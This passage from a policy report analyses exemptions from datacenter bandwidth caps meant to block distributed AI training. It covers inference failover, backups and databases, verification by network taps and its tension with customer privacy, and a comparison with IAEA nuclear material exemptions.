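| Inference failover | Both ways | Seconds | Receiving end | None for requests; approved files for new models | Too many approved files |
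| Storage tiering | Out to the archive, back when someone reads | Hours to days | Neither end | Separate equipment | An overlooked link to accelerators |
| Training datasets | One way | Days | Receiving end | One-way incoming links | A second exemption for outgoing data |

Cache fill is easy to exempt because the content moves in one direction and neither end needs accelerators. Film transfers can also wait until night. A developer that wanted to use the exemption for training would have to add accelerators, a fast return path and links between the two, any of which an inspector might notice. Cold backups have similar advantages, and a hold does little harm if nobody expects to read the data that day.

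Inference failover has almost none of these advantages. It sends data both ways, users expect answers within seconds, and the requests have to reach accelerators. A site of 100,000 accelerators needs 16–67 Gbps for text failover. At that rate, sites could exchange compressed updates for a 6-trillion-parameter model about 5,200 to 21,600 times in 90 days, so an exemption large enough for text fails the test.

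Lucid Computing's random routing is the main published attempt to make request traffic useless for training, but it would work less well between sites than between pods. Its calculations assume that each router chooses among at least 100 pods, so a message reaches a particular pod at most 1% of the time. If a router chose among five sites, a message would reach the right site 20% of the time, and the pods there could then share it over the site's own network. A regulator would probably have to leave request traffic under the cap and accept that a 1 Gbps cap blocks most of it. Under a 100 Gbps cap, text requests wouldn't need an exemption.

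Live databases are safe to exempt only if they are on separate equipment. They can't tolerate a 24-hour hold, they send too much for a small budget, and two active sites need traffic in both directions. Where databases and accelerators share a network, none of the six designs works until the operator separates them. Until then, the operator could give its most important records priority under the ordinary cap.

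### Inspection and customers' confidentiality

Network taps could help inspectors check most of these exemptions. In Cankaya's design, a tap copies the traffic on a link, notes the time, and sends the verifier only the addressing information and a hash of the contents. The operator keeps the contents and, if the verifier later questions a transfer, supplies them to a secure group of computers, which checks that they match the hash and the operator's declaration.

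The equipment would be cheap even at a busy cloud site. Cankaya estimates that an AI datacenter with 200,000 GPUs sends about 0.6 Tbps to the outside, and budgets for taps that can handle 100 times as much, or 60 Tbps. The parts for those taps would cost about $885,000, not counting physical security. Traffic from Google's copying service would average 2.6 Tbps per region if it were spread evenly over 43 regions. A busy region could have several times that and still stay under 60 Tbps.

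Storing the contents is a bigger task. A site that had to keep 67 Gbps of requests for 90 days would need about 65 PB of storage, which would cost $0.7–2.6 million a year at the disk prices assumed earlier. Backups are easier because the destination stores them anyway.

Customers may object more strongly than operators. Many AI services promise to delete requests immediately or not to record them at all, and an operator can't keep that promise if it has to produce the originals months later. Cankaya notes that the law on keeping such data varies from case to case. The addressing information can also be sensitive, because it shows who exchanged data, when and how much. Hashes hide contents well, but a verifier could guess a short message and check whether its hash matches. Cankaya proposes dividing the data before hashing to make such guessing impractical.

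Encryption doesn't necessarily prevent inspection. An operator that holds the keys can supply them after a session ends, and Cankaya says user traffic often reaches the edge of a datacenter already decrypted. But some hardware hides the keys even from the operator, and some cloud customers pay for that protection so that no one else, including their provider, can read their data. Customers who encrypt their own backups create the same problem, since the operator can't open the files for an inspector.

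Evidence that a country is following the rules may also make that country less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff". They assume that some datacenters will hold military and intelligence secrets, which makes the tradeoff especially severe. One of their solutions resembles Cankaya's. Network hardware records a code for each piece of traffic so that an operator can later prove what it sent. They say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unclear. They think rules about what datacenters compute cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

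Inspectors can verify most exemptions without reading the data. They can trace cables to confirm that equipment is separate, measure traffic to check one-way links and budgets, and examine the locks on sealed backups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as an advantage of bandwidth limits, because everything that passes through a limiter can stay encrypted. Only the exemption for approved model files requires someone to examine contents, and those files belong mostly to AI developers, not to hospitals or banks. A regulator who wants to protect customers' privacy therefore has good reason to prefer physical restrictions, even though they cost operators more.

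### Exemptions in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long combined a broad rule with narrow exemptions. Under its model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a country accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and paragraphs 36 to 38 cover exemptions.

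The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, a regulation that applies these rules, lists three kinds of material for which the government may request an exemption: gram quantities in instrument sensors, material used in non-nuclear activities, and plutonium containing more than 80% plutonium-238. The exempt material must stay within the quantity limits in the safeguards agreements.

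The plutonium-238 exemption is the closest model for exemptions from a link cap. Plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238 gives off too much heat to be practical for weapons, whatever its owner intends. Storage without fast links to accelerators is similarly safe to exempt because of a physical property, rather than because its owner promises not to use it for training.

The quantity limits resemble a volume budget. The model agreement also lets a country exempt small amounts regardless of their use, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with uranium counted according to its enrichment. This is far below the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. The limit applies to the whole country, so many small exemptions cannot add up to more than one kilogram. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large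 models across many datacenters with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a link-cap regulator would need a similar total limit, because developers could otherwise train a large model across many small sites that were each exempt.

The agreement also requires safeguards to apply again to exempt material if a country plans to process or store it together with safeguarded material. By analogy, data storage would lose its exemption as soon as the operator connected it to the accelerators' network.

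The comparison with plutonium fails because exempt data is harder for inspectors to measure. An exempt kilogram of plutonium is a fixed quantity, but a daily data budget renews every day, and developers can copy and compress data. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, whereas a recent method from Google cut the bandwidth needed for training more than two-hundredfold. If a regulator set a limit with an eightfold margin, a single improvement in training methods could eliminate it.

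Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering may be possible but must leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This standard suits sealed backups, because an inspector can check afterwards whether anyone opened the storage. It suits an uncapped two-way link less well, because an inspector who discovers a training run weeks later can punish the developer but can't undo the exchanges. The IAEA may still be able to find diverted plutonium before anyone builds a weapon. With data, a regulator has similar time to act only if the exemption includes a delay, such as a 24-hour hold.
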